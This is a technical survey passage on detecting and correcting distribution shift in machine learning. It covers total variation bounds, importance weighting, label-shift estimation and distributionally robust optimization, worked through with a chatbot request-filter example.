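With equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, the bound is 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's overall accuracy, so an accuracy of 62% gives a bound of 0.24. With unequal numbers, the developer has to use the separate accuracies on training and deployment inputs. For example, if 90% of the inputs come from training, a classifier that always answers "training" has an overall accuracy of 90%, but the bound is 0.

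The measured accuracy is itself uncertain. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, subtract a multiple of its standard error. If the domain classifier is 62% accurate on each of two held-out sets of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the sum is

√(0.62 × 0.38/1000 + 0.62 × 0.38/1000) ≈ 0.022

For 95% confidence, the multiple is 1.645, so the bound falls from 0.24 to about 0.20. With 100 inputs in each set, it would be about 0.13. The correction relies on a normal approximation, so it needs reasonably large samples.

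If the distance is at least 0.20, the total variation bound can't guarantee an error below 25% for a model with 5% error on P, but the model's actual error may not have risen. For example, if a software update adds a new version number to every request, a domain classifier can be 100% accurate while a filter that ignores version numbers performs exactly as before. High domain classifier accuracy is a reason to look at what has changed.

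Low accuracy is not evidence of safety either, since the domain classifier may be poor. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the estimate falls short of the true distance by twice the domain classifier's excess risk. If the best possible classifier were 80% accurate, the distance would be 0.60, but a classifier with 62% accuracy would give an estimate of 0.24, which is 0.36 too low. The paper suggests that two distributions are close if no classifier gives a large lower bound. This inference is reasonable only if one of the classifiers is nearly optimal, which the samples alone can't establish.

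Tests can miss small shifts. Michel and Näf simulated 12-dimensional data in which 1% of the deployment inputs came from a different distribution, and trained a random forest to distinguish 10,000 training inputs from 10,000 deployment inputs. With the usual cutoff, which assigns an input to deployment when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, a test found no significant difference (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, the forest assigned 75 deployment inputs and only 13 training inputs to deployment, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0009). A cutoff of 0.5 gives the best average accuracy for a perfect classifier, but here the noise from the 99% of unchanged inputs hid the change. A new kind of attack on a request filter could well affect a similarly small share of inputs. A developer who tries several cutoffs and reports the best one needs a larger correction, and Michel and Näf provide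 a bound that accounts for the search.

Other lower bounds use a restricted set of functions instead of a domain classifier, and take the largest difference in any function's average between the two samples. *Lipschitz Variational Approximation of Total Variation Distance* (Ding, 2023) limits how fast the functions can change with the input. For an exponential distribution with rate 0.5 and a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, the restricted distance is 0.51 and the total variation distance is 0.61. Allowing steeper functions closes this gap in theory, but on a fixed sample, steep enough functions can separate every training input from every deployment input, and the estimate returns to 1.

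Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions built from a kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that its estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size, in any number of dimensions. But the MMD itself may also shrink as the number of dimensions grows. In one of their examples, two normal distributions differ by the same amount in every coordinate. As the number of coordinates rises from 1 to 5 to 10, the MMD given by their formula falls from 0.29 to 0.12 to 0.02, while the total variation distance rises from 0.28 to 0.57 to 0.74. The kernel's width is fixed in this example, and the MMD would fall less with a wider kernel. For this kernel, half the MMD is a lower bound on total variation, so the bound would be only 0.01 with 10 coordinates.

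### Upper bounds and the assumptions behind them

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) under P:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q)/2)

Suppose both input distributions are normal with the same spread, and one coordinate shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. The KL divergence is 0.005, so the total variation distance is at most 0.05, and its true value is 0.04. If 100 independent coordinates each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.5, the bound is 0.50 and the true distance is 0.38.

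This works because the developer has assumed the form of both distributions. Otherwise they would have to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that the estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly. One popular method estimates a lower bound on the KL divergence, but Pinsker's inequality requires an upper bound here. The KL divergence is also infinite whenever some inputs occur under P but never under Q. For uniform distributions on the intervals from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1, it is infinite in both directions, although the total variation distance is only 0.5.

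Knowing how the data arose can be more useful. If a developer knows that 97% of traffic still comes from P and the other 3% comes from a new source, the distance is at most 0.03, whatever the new source contains. This follows from Michel and Näf's formula for contaminated data, in which the distance is the contaminated share times the distance between the old and new sources. It is hard to verify, however, that the 97% hasn't changed.

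### The proxy A-distance and learned features

The proxy A-distance rescales the domain classifier's result. If ε is the classifier's error on balanced held-out data, the proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. An accuracy of 62% gives 0.48, twice the earlier figure of 0.24. Ben-David and colleagues introduced the measure in 2006 to estimate a distance that depends on the model class.

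Samples are enough to estimate a class-based distance when the class is not too rich, so the distance allows an upper confidence bound. But the developer must find the best domain classifier in the class, which ordinary training may not do. The domain classifiers must also be able to pick out every set on which two models disagree. Suppose half of a thermometer's training readings are 0 and half are 1, while all deployment readings are 0.5. Two rules with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on every deployment reading and no training reading, so the class-based distance is 1. A domain classifier with a single threshold is at most 75% accurate and gives an estimate of 0.5.

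Developers often measure the distance between the training and deployment distributions of features that a neural network computes from the inputs. Michel and Näf note that such a mapping cannot increase the total variation distance, so a lower bound computed from features also holds for the raw inputs. A small distance between the feature distributions does not imply a small distance between the input distributions, because the features may leave out whatever has changed.

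Suppose a phrase is a threat in English but harmless in Polish, and occurs equally often in both languages. Training requests are 90% English and deployment requests are 10% English. If the features record only whether the phrase occurs, their distribution is the same in both settings, so any domain classifier that uses them is 50% accurate. But the share of requests with the phrase that are harmful falls from 90% to 10%. This is pure covariate shift when the input is the full text, but concept shift in the feature space. A low distance between the feature distributions is even less informative if the developer trained the features to make training and deployment inputs indistinguishable.

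### TRACE

Sometimes a developer retrains a model on deployment data and needs to know whether the new version still works for the original users. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a medical imaging model from hospital A that a developer updates with data from hospital B's scanners. Their method bounds the change in risk on P when a model trained on Q replaces one trained on P:

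|R_P(new) − R_P(old)| ≤ gaps + c × output change + (L_old + L_new) × W + remainder

The bound comes from moving between the two risks in five steps. Two steps go between a model's risk on its training sample and its true risk, and the "gaps" estimate these differences from held-out data. Another step replaces the old model with the new one on the same deployment inputs. It adds c times the average distance between the models' outputs to the bound, where c is the most the loss can change per unit of output. The other two steps change the data while keeping the model fixed. Each adds L × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs and L is the most that model's loss can change per unit change in the input. The remainder allows for sampling error. Changing the data with the new model fixed also bounds the difference between that model's risks on P and Q by L_new × W.

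All of this assumes covariate shift and a bounded loss, and Anjidani and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee under label or concept shift. It also requires L, which is intractable to compute for a large neural network, so they measure how steeply the loss changes at each held-out example and use the 99th percentile as a proxy. This can underestimate L. If the loss is flat around 99.5% of examples and very steep around the rest, the percentile is 0. Their theorem assumes that the percentile is at least as large as the true L, which they can't check from the data. In the experiments they also compute W with squared distances. Moving every input by 0.1 then counts as 0.01, so the shift term can be much too small.

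On two artificial datasets, the score they used for ranking rose with the true change in risk, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. The bound itself was very loose, at about 34 to 131 times the true change in the seven runs they report in detail. In their linear regression example, the formula they give for the weights makes the true change quadratic in the size of the shift. When a small shift halves, the true change therefore falls to about a quarter and the bound only to about half, although they use the example to argue that the two shrink at the same rate.

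Attributing the bound to separate sources is also doubtful. In one artificial dataset, moving the data four times as far raised the bound from 2.09 to 32.72, but the shift term was only 0.005 of the new total, and output change made up nearly all the rest. The output changed because the shift had caused retraining to produce a different model, so the largest term did not identify the original cause.

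Anjidani and colleagues also fine-tuned an image classifier on paintings and measured the effect on photographs. They used either Wasserstein distance or MMD to choose which paintings to label. Under the MMD policy, the output change rose from 28 to 67 as labels accumulated, which they interpret as a hidden instability that harmed the model. However, the change in error on photographs was smaller under the MMD policy in all five rounds, ending at 4.5 percentage points versus 5.1.

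The method's most practical test was to identify harmful updates among 20 models fine-tuned on sketches. At the main threshold, it separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly (AUROC 1.00), while a simple baseline using the model's confidence scored 0.98. The methods tied at two other thresholds. Because the distance between inputs was nearly constant across the 20 candidates, the score effectively measured only output change. The result makes output change a promising warning sign for model updates, but it is not evidence that the shift term works.

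### Estimating covariate and concept shift together

The bound by Chen and Xia also uses a Wasserstein distance between inputs, and they address a problem in estimating it. In many dimensions, two samples from the same distribution are far apart, because each point's nearest neighbour in the other sample is far away. This excess distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for samples of size n in d dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data.

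To fix this, they split each sample in half and measure two kinds of distance. Distances between a training half and a deployment half include both the shift and the sampling error, while distances between halves of the same sample include only the sampling error. They average the squared distances of each kind, subtract the second average from the first, and take the square root. If the distances are 10.05 between samples and 10 within them, the estimate is √(101 − 100), or about 1. In simulations with 70-dimensional normal data, this estimate was close to the true distance, while the ordinary estimate was far too high. They prove that the estimate converges if the distributions don't have heavy tails, but the theorem doesn't specify how large the samples must be.

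To estimate concept shift, Chen and Xia use the distance calculation's pairing of training and deployment inputs and average the difference between the paired labels. This estimate is too high when labels are random. If every label is a fair coin flip in both settings, there is no concept shift, yet half of the pairs disagree and the estimate is 0.5. Chen and Xia bound this error by the sum of two terms, one for each setting, each the square root of the lowest squared error that any model can reach in that setting. The overestimate is conservative because it makes the bound on test risk larger.

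Chen and Xia tested the estimators on ColoredMNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits whose colours change between training and testing. The estimated bound tracked the test error during training. Two methods that reduce the difference between feature distributions had smaller bounds and lower test errors than ERM. The inputs to the bound were the network's features, so L depended only on the final linear layer, and they could calculate it instead of using a percentile. This makes the result more convincing than TRACE's, but it required deployment labels.

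### Failures that unlabelled inputs do not reveal

The most important of these is concept shift. Suppose a chatbot's developer changes its policy so that a kind of request making up 5% of traffic now counts as harmful. As with the swapped cat and dog labels, the inputs haven't changed, so every distance between the old and new input distributions is 0. But a filter that used to pass all of these requests correctly now gets them wrong, so its error rises by 5 percentage points.

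Even when a shift shows up in the inputs, its effect on risk may be unclear. For the phrase filter, we cannot tell whether the error has risen or fallen from the exact distance between the training and deployment inputs alone.

Rare failures can be missing from the sample. If one request in 1,000 is a new kind of attack, a random sample of 1,000 deployment requests has a 37% chance of containing none.

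## Reweighting the training data when the shift can be estimated

A developer who can estimate how training and deployment data differ can compensate by giving some training examples more influence than others. The importance weight of an example z = (x, y) is the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P, w(z) = q(z)/p(z). Averaging weight times loss over the training distribution gives the risk on the deployment distribution:

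E_P[w(z) ℓ(z)] = ∫ (q(z)/p(z)) ℓ(z) p(z) dz = ∫ ℓ(z) q(z) dz = R_Q

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) traces the use of this identity against covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In practice, the developer chooses the model with the lowest weighted average loss on the training sample.

The identity requires overlap, meaning that every example that can occur under Q can also occur under P. If 3% of deployment requests are of a kind that never occurs in training, reweighting the training data cannot account for them. The weighted average covers only the other 97%, so the true error can be up to 3 percentage points higher than that average.

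Under covariate shift p(y | x) cancels and the weight is q(x)/p(x). Under label shift p(x | y) cancels and the weight is q(y)/p(y). For the request filter, whose traffic is 1% harmful and whose training data are 50% harmful, the label weights are 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 for harmful requests and 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 for harmless ones. The weighted training error is

0.50 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 1.98 × 0.08 = 0.0794

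which is the filter's true error in traffic. A developer who took the same change for covariate shift would use weights of 0.17 for requests with a suspicious phrase and 1.94 for the rest, and would get 2.6%.

### When weights change the best model

Under covariate shift, weights matter when the model class is too simple to fit the data everywhere. Suppose y = x², the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2 in equal numbers, and the developer fits a straight line by least squares. The best line is y = 2x − 1/3. If the deployment inputs are only 1 and 2, in equal numbers, the weights are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The weighted fit is then y = 3x − 2, which is exactly right at both points, while the unweighted line has an average squared error of 0.28 there. An unweighted quadratic fit would have returned x², so weighting could not have improved it.

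Under label shift the correct answer for a given input can change, so weights can affect which predictor training selects, however rich the class is. With the weights 0.02 and 1.98, training would select the filter that never flags anything over the phrase filter. If a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, the phrase filter is better, so the developer should include both the weights and how much worse a miss is in the loss.

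### Weights from a domain classifier

For covariate shift, the developer can get the weights from the kind of domain classifier that also gives evidence of a shift. Suppose it trains on n_P training inputs and n_Q deployment inputs, and assigns an input x the probability d(x) of coming from deployment. If these probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × d(x)/(1 − d(x))

With equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, an input with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1, where small errors change the weight most. An input with d = 0.99 gets a weight of 99, but one with d = 0.98 gets only 49. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that nothing guarantees the weights from a logistic regression are correct.

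A domain classifier can also fail by separating the two samples perfectly, which gives every training example a weight of 0. The version number from a software update can cause this. The developer should leave it out, since it doesn't affect whether a request is harmful. But leaving out a feature that does affect the label can turn covariate shift into concept shift.

Kernel mean matching chooses weights, without a classifier, that make the average features of the training inputs match those of the deployment inputs. It takes a lot of computation because it uses a matrix with a row and a column for every example. Lipton and colleagues could not run a label-shift version of it on more than about 8,000 examples.

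### Variance and effective sample size

Even correct weights have a cost. With n training examples, the variance of the weighted average loss is

(E_P[w²ℓ²] − R_Q²)/n

If the loss is at most M, the first term is at most M² × E_P[w²], so the second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], limits the variance. This second moment is 1 when there is no shift and grows as the weights become more uneven. A common rule of thumb is that n weighted examples give about as precise an estimate as n/E_P[w²] unweighted ones. This number is called the effective sample size.

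For the filter, the second moment is 0.50 × 0.02² + 0.50 × 1.98² = 1.96, so 10,000 training examples count as about 5,100, because the harmful half of the training set hardly contributes. The reverse shift, where 1% of training requests and 50% of traffic are harmful, is much harder to correct. The weights are 50 and 0.51, the second moment is about 25, and 10,000 examples count as about 400. Total variation distance is 0.49 in both directions, so it doesn't show how hard a shift is to correct.

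The second moment of the weights can be infinite even when P and Q overlap everywhere. If training and deployment inputs are both normal with the same mean, the second moment is infinite whenever the deployment standard deviation is at least √2 times the training one, because the weights grow too fast in the tails. Small shifts in many coordinates also add up. If the means of 100 independent normal coordinates each move by 0.1 standard deviations, the second moment is e, about 2.7. If they each move by 0.3, it is e⁹, about 8,100, and 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of little more than one.

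Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, point out simple cases where weighting fails. They prove guarantees for bounded weights and for unbounded weights with a bounded second moment. The logarithm of the second moment is a Rényi divergence between the two distributions, so this condition limits how far Q can be from P.

Capping the weights lowers the variance but adds bias. In the reversed filter example, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from about 400 to about 2,900, but harmful requests then make up 17% of the weighted training data instead of the true 50%. Lee and Ma describe a result for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method for fitting curves, in which capped weights give the best possible worst-case rate if the true weights have a finite second moment. If the true weights are bounded, the method achieves that rate without any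 weights, given the right penalty.

### Doubly robust estimation

The weights in these calculations were exact, whereas a developer has only estimates of them. Doubly robust estimation reduces the harm from errors in the weights by adding a pilot model g, trained on the labelled data to predict y from x. For squared error and estimated weights ŵ, the developer minimizes

average over training data of ŵ(x) [(y − f(x))² − (g(x) − f(x))²] + average over deployment inputs of (g(x) − f(x))²

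The last term treats the pilot's predictions as labels for the deployment inputs. The rest uses the real training labels to correct for the pilot's errors. If the weights are right, the two terms with g cancel on average and leave the ordinary weighted risk. If the pilot is right, the bracket averages to the label noise whatever f is, so errors in the weights don't affect the choice of f.

Suppose the model is a single number, the true average label is 0.8 in training and deployment, and there is no shift, so all the true weights are 1. With a pilot prediction of 0.4 and estimated weights of 0.5, the doubly robust answer on a large sample is

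0.4 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6

With weights of 1 or a pilot prediction of 0.8, the answer would be 0.8, however bad the other estimate was.

Lee and Ma prove the first finite-sample bounds for this method. The excess risk on Q is at most 4 times the error of the weights times the error of the pilot, plus terms for sampling error, with both errors measured as root mean squares over the training inputs. If the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the product term is 0.08, and halving both errors reduces it to 0.02. The bound for plain weighting contains the error of the weights without multiplying it by the error of the pilot, so plain weighting needs much better weights to be competitive.

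The bounds assume that the model class contains the true regression function, which gives the average label for each input. This is a serious restriction because, if the true weights are also bounded, an unweighted fit to the training data converges to the right function too. The bounds therefore don't cover fitting a straight line to a curved function, where weighting helps most.

Lee and Ma also claim that, for models with finitely many parameters, the error shrinks like 1/n regardless of how accurate the weights and the pilot are. The single-number example contradicts this claim as stated, and shows that at least one of the two estimates has to become accurate. With weights of 0.5 and a pilot prediction of 0.4, the answer stays near 0.6 however much data the developer collects, and the excess risk stays near 0.04.

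### Networks that fit all their training data

A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly. It then has no mistakes to trade off against each other, so weighting the examples may have little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

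Byrd and Lipton compared predictions on individual test images to see whether the networks had learned the same boundary. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The comparison is not quite fair because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes much of the random variation, so the weights may still have some effect.

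Their explanation comes from earlier theory on linear models. When a model separates the classes, it can always lower the cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its parameters, so the parameters grow without limit. The examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest examples. That boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy for well-classified examples, an example with margin m and weight w has the loss

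w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This reduction matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, turned this explanation into theorems. For a linear model on separable data, the weights change how fast the boundary converges but not where it ends up. If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights also change the final solution. Even on separable data, convergence can be so slow that the weights may still matter when a developer stops a realistic training run. In the paper's bound, the distance from the final boundary shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. The experiments used only small artificial datasets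 and a network with five hidden units, but Byrd and Lipton's results show the effect in larger networks.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) lists several other methods that learn the weights during training. Xu and colleagues expect the influence of these weights to fade too.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, restored part of the effect of weighting the training examples, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The L2 penalty is an awkward remedy because how much the weighting matters then depends on the penalty's strength, which is unrelated to the shift. Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect. In a simulated label shift with ten classes of images, weighting improved the weighted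 test accuracy at first, but the benefit wore off with further training.

None of this affects the use of weights for evaluation. The weighted error on held-out training data estimates R_Q for a fixed model, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop training or how strong a penalty to apply.

### Black-box shift estimation

To correct for label shift, the developer needs to know the proportions of the labels in deployment, but has no deployment labels. Lipton and colleagues estimate these proportions from an existing classifier's predictions, using a method called black-box shift estimation. It uses the fact that, under label shift, a fixed classifier flags the same fraction of harmful requests in deployment as in training, and likewise for harmless requests. The procedure has four steps.

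1. Split the labelled training data and train a classifier on one half.
2. On the other half, measure how often each combination of prediction and true label occurs. These frequencies form the confusion matrix C.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled deployment inputs and record how often it makes each prediction, as a vector μ.
4. Solve C w = μ for the weights w, by inverting the matrix.

For the filter, C and μ give two equations, one for flagged requests and one for the rest:

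0.49 × w_harmful + 0.04 × w_harmless = 0.089

0.01 × w_harmful + 0.46 × w_harmless = 0.911

The solution is w_harmful = 0.02 and w_harmless = 1.98. With two labels there is a shorter way to the harmful share, which is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the two flag rates:

(0.089 − 0.08)/(0.98 − 0.08) = 0.01

The classifier can be inaccurate, but it must flag harmful and harmless requests at different rates. If it flagged 60% of harmful and 40% of harmless requests, the denominator would be 0.2 instead of 0.9, and an error in the flag rate would affect the estimate 4.5 times as much. If the two rates were equal, the matrix would have no inverse. Every label that occurs in deployment must also occur in training.

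When harmful requests are this rare, small errors in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate of their share. If the developer put the false-alarm rate at 8.5%, the estimated harmful share would be 0.004/0.895, or 0.45%, less than half the true value. At 9%, the estimate would be negative. With 1,000 harmless requests in the held-out data, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about 0.9 percentage points, so the estimated harmful share of 1% is barely distinguishable from 0. Reducing the resulting error in that share to 0.1 points would take about 90,000 held-out harmless requests.

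Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with 0 before retraining, because a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong. They also suggest correcting only when a test shows that the prediction rates have changed, because an unnecessary correction adds noise. Their error bound grows with the size of the weights, and they conclude that a developer who knows nothing about the deployment proportions should collect equal numbers of each label. The filter's balanced training set is therefore a reasonable design, as long as someone corrects for it later.

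They simulated label shift on images of digits and everyday objects, and found that retraining small networks with the estimated weights improved accuracy. On the everyday objects, they trained for only ten passes over the data. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that much longer training would have reduced the benefit.

### Correcting the scores instead of retraining

If the classifier outputs probabilities, the developer can adjust them for the new proportions without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful change by the ratio of the two weights:

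new odds = old odds × w_harmful/w_harmless

For the filter, the ratio is 0.02/1.98 = 1/99. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which the correction reduces to 1 to 1, so the corrected score is about 0.50. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.08. For a request that the phrase filter flags, the correction reproduces the fall from 92% to 11%.

This correction works however long the network has trained, but it requires calibrated scores, so that, for example, 99% of requests with a score of 0.99 are harmful. If only 95% were, the correct new probability would be 0.16, not 0.50. Large networks are often overconfident, so the developer should first recalibrate the scores on held-out training data.

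### Regularized and maximum-likelihood versions

Inverting a matrix amplifies noise, especially when there are many labels. A regularized version of black-box shift estimation adds a penalty for weights far from 1, which lowers variance but biases the estimates towards "no shift".

Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the scores themselves to find the label proportions that make the observed deployment scores most probable. One algorithm starts from the training proportions, corrects every deployment score to the current proportions, averages the corrected scores to get new proportions, and repeats both steps. For the phrase filter, the estimated harmful share goes from 50% to 10.2%, then 5.4%, then 3.8%, and eventually settles at 1%. Covariate shift would imply the first round's estimate of 10.2%, because that round leaves p(y | x) as it was in training.

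Garg, Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on artificial data and two image datasets with simulated shifts in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). When the scores were well calibrated, maximum likelihood had the lowest error throughout, and its mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower than that of the other methods. They attribute the advantage to information that the confusion matrix discards, because it records scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same prediction. To check this, they ran maximum likelihood on these coarse predictions alone, and it did about as well as matrix inversion.

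Without calibration, matrix inversion can be more accurate than maximum likelihood. In one of their examples, the error of maximum likelihood is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. Suppose a classifier trained on two equally common classes is right 84% of the time but reports 95% confidence. If one class makes up 10% of deployment data, maximum likelihood estimates its share at about 20%, no matter how much data there is. Matrix inversion would get it right, because it uses the measured error rates rather than the reported confidence. Maximum likelihood is therefore the better choice only if the developer has enough held-out data to calibrate the scores.

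### Bayesian and online versions

All three methods return a single estimate. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) instead computes a joint probability distribution over the label proportions and the confusion matrix, which gives a range of plausible values for each proportion. The method also assumes that similar labels, such as "car" and "bus", behave alike, so data on common labels can improve the estimates for rare ones. On images with 100 labels and a simulated shift, the total error in the estimated proportions was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for maximum likelihood and 1.62 for matrix inversion.

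These results need confirmation. Kimura reports an error of 2.10 for the iterative maximum-likelihood algorithm on the same data, but the absolute differences between two sets of proportions can't add up to more than 2. The algorithm also maximizes the same function as the maximum-likelihood method, so their errors should be close.

Label proportions may also keep changing after deployment. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeat black-box shift estimation on each new batch of unlabelled data. They weight each label's loss on the stored training data by its estimated proportion, then adjust the model by a small step. Unlike Lipton and colleagues, they keep negative estimates, because replacing them with 0 would bias the risk estimate. Since the best step size depends on how fast the proportions drift, they run several learners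 with different step sizes and combine them.

Over T rounds, their method's average risk exceeds that of the best model for each round by at most order (V/T)^(1/3), where V is the total change in the label proportions. This bound halves if the proportions change one-eighth as fast. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues has a guarantee only relative to the best single model for the whole period, which may perform poorly if the proportions change a lot.

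### Choosing between the two assumptions

Developers can start from causal knowledge when deciding whether to assume label shift, and unlabelled data can sometimes rule it out. If label shift holds, training inputs weighted by the estimated label weights should have the same distribution as the deployment inputs. Lipton and colleagues propose comparing the two with a kernel test. Suppose 40% of harmful and 10% of harmless training requests are long. If 1% of traffic is harmful, then under label shift 10.3% of traffic should be long. If the developer finds that 25% is long, something other than the label proportions has changed.

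There is no such test for covariate shift, but a few deployment labels can distinguish it from label shift. Of 20 requests flagged by the phrase filter, about 2 will be harmful under label shift, compared with about 18 under covariate shift.

Often neither assumption holds, for example when an unobserved factor affects both inputs and labels. Suppose the filter catches 98% of harmful requests in every language but wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests in English and 14% in Polish. Harmless training requests are half English and half Polish, so the overall false-alarm rate in training is 8%. In deployment, 80% of requests are in Polish, and 1% of requests in each language are harmful. The flag rate is then 12.5%, and black-box shift estimation gives a harmful share of 5%, five times the true share. Correcting with this estimate turns a score of 0.99 into 0.84, whereas the true share would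 give 0.50.

Label shift holds exactly within each language, and applying the method to English and Polish separately gives 1% for both. Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains*. Their example is influenza, which causes different symptoms in children and adults. Within each age group, only the share of infected people changes from year to year. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each group, so they first train models on clusters of similar groups. They then combine these models for each group and refine the result with that group's own weights. They report substantial improvements over existing methods on artificial and real data.

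Grouping works only if the developer knows the groups and the assumption holds within each one. An attacker can break the assumption in every group. Suppose the harmful share of traffic rises to 2%, but attackers reword half of their requests so that the filter misses them. The flag rate is 8.8%, slightly lower than before, and black-box shift estimation puts the harmful share at 0.9%. The correct weights now depend on both the input and the label, and the developer can't estimate them from unlabelled traffic alone. The developer then needs deployment labels, or a training method that guards against a range of possible weights.

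## Training for the worst shift within a set distance

A developer who cannot estimate the deployment distribution may still be able to say which distributions are plausible. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model whose worst risk over such a set is lowest:

minimize over models h: the largest R_Q(h) over all Q in the ambiguity set

The ambiguity set usually contains every distribution within a distance r of the training distribution P, and setting r = 0 gives ERM. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach. In 1958 he studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

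### The worst case over a total variation ball

Suppose Q is at a total variation distance of r from P. Turning P into Q then means taking a share r of the probability from some examples and giving it to others. The risk rises most if this share comes from the examples with the lowest losses and all of it goes to an example with the highest possible loss, ℓ_max. Therefore

worst risk = R_P + r × (ℓ_max − average loss on the removed share)

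A distribution closer to P can't be worse, because moving more probability to the highest loss never lowers the risk.

Kuhn and colleagues prove this result in another form. They add r × ℓ_max to (1 − r) times the average loss on the remaining, higher-loss part of P. That average is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. In their commentary, they write that the high-loss examples lose probability, but their formula and proof remove it from the low-loss examples.

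For example, suppose five equally likely examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the highest possible loss is 1. The average is 0.30. With r = 0.2, the worst distribution drops one of the examples with loss 0.1 and puts its probability on a loss of 1, which raises the risk to 0.48. The simple bound R_P + r gives 0.50 because it treats the dropped example as if its loss were 0.

Using the worst case can change which model is chosen. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.32 on all five examples. ERM selects the first model because its average loss is lower. But the second model's worst case is 0.32 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.456, which is lower than the first model's, so DRO selects the second. When ℓ_max is the same for every model, DRO over a total variation ball is equivalent to ignoring the share r of training examples with the lowest loss and minimizing the average loss on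 the rest.

With an unbounded loss such as cross-entropy, ℓ_max can be infinite, which makes the worst case infinite for every radius above 0. One remedy is to restrict the ball to reweighted versions of P. The removed probability then goes to the hardest example that can occur under P, and the worst case for the first model is 0.30 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.44. But this makes training very sensitive to single examples. With 10,000 training examples and r = 0.1, the hardest one gets about 1,000 times its usual weight. If its label is wrong, whether by accident or because an attacker changed it, training mostly teaches the model to reproduce that mistake for as long as the example remains the hardest.

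### Duals and other divergences

Searching over all distributions in the ball would be slow. A dual problem gives the same worst risk by searching over one or two numbers. For total variation it is

r × ℓ_max + min over τ of {(1 − r) × τ + E_P[max(ℓ − τ, 0)]}

For the five examples, the best τ is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.48. A developer can adjust τ and the model's parameters together by gradient descent, so DRO need not take much more computation than ordinary training.

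Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give duals for a family of divergences that limit the importance weights. The χ² divergence limits their second moment, which also determines the effective sample size in reweighting. If the second moment may be at most 1 + 2ρ, the worst risk is

min over η of {√(1 + 2ρ) × √(E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]) + η}

The worst risk is at most the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss. DRO with a χ² ball therefore penalizes models whose loss varies a lot between examples. The five losses have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so if the second moment of the weights can be as high as 1.04, the worst risk is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.35.

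Another option is to cap every weight at 1/α. The worst risk is then the average loss on the hardest fraction α of the training distribution. When α is 0.2, the worst risk for the five examples is 0.8. Minimizing this risk limits the average loss on every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the training data, even if the developer doesn't know which subgroups exist.

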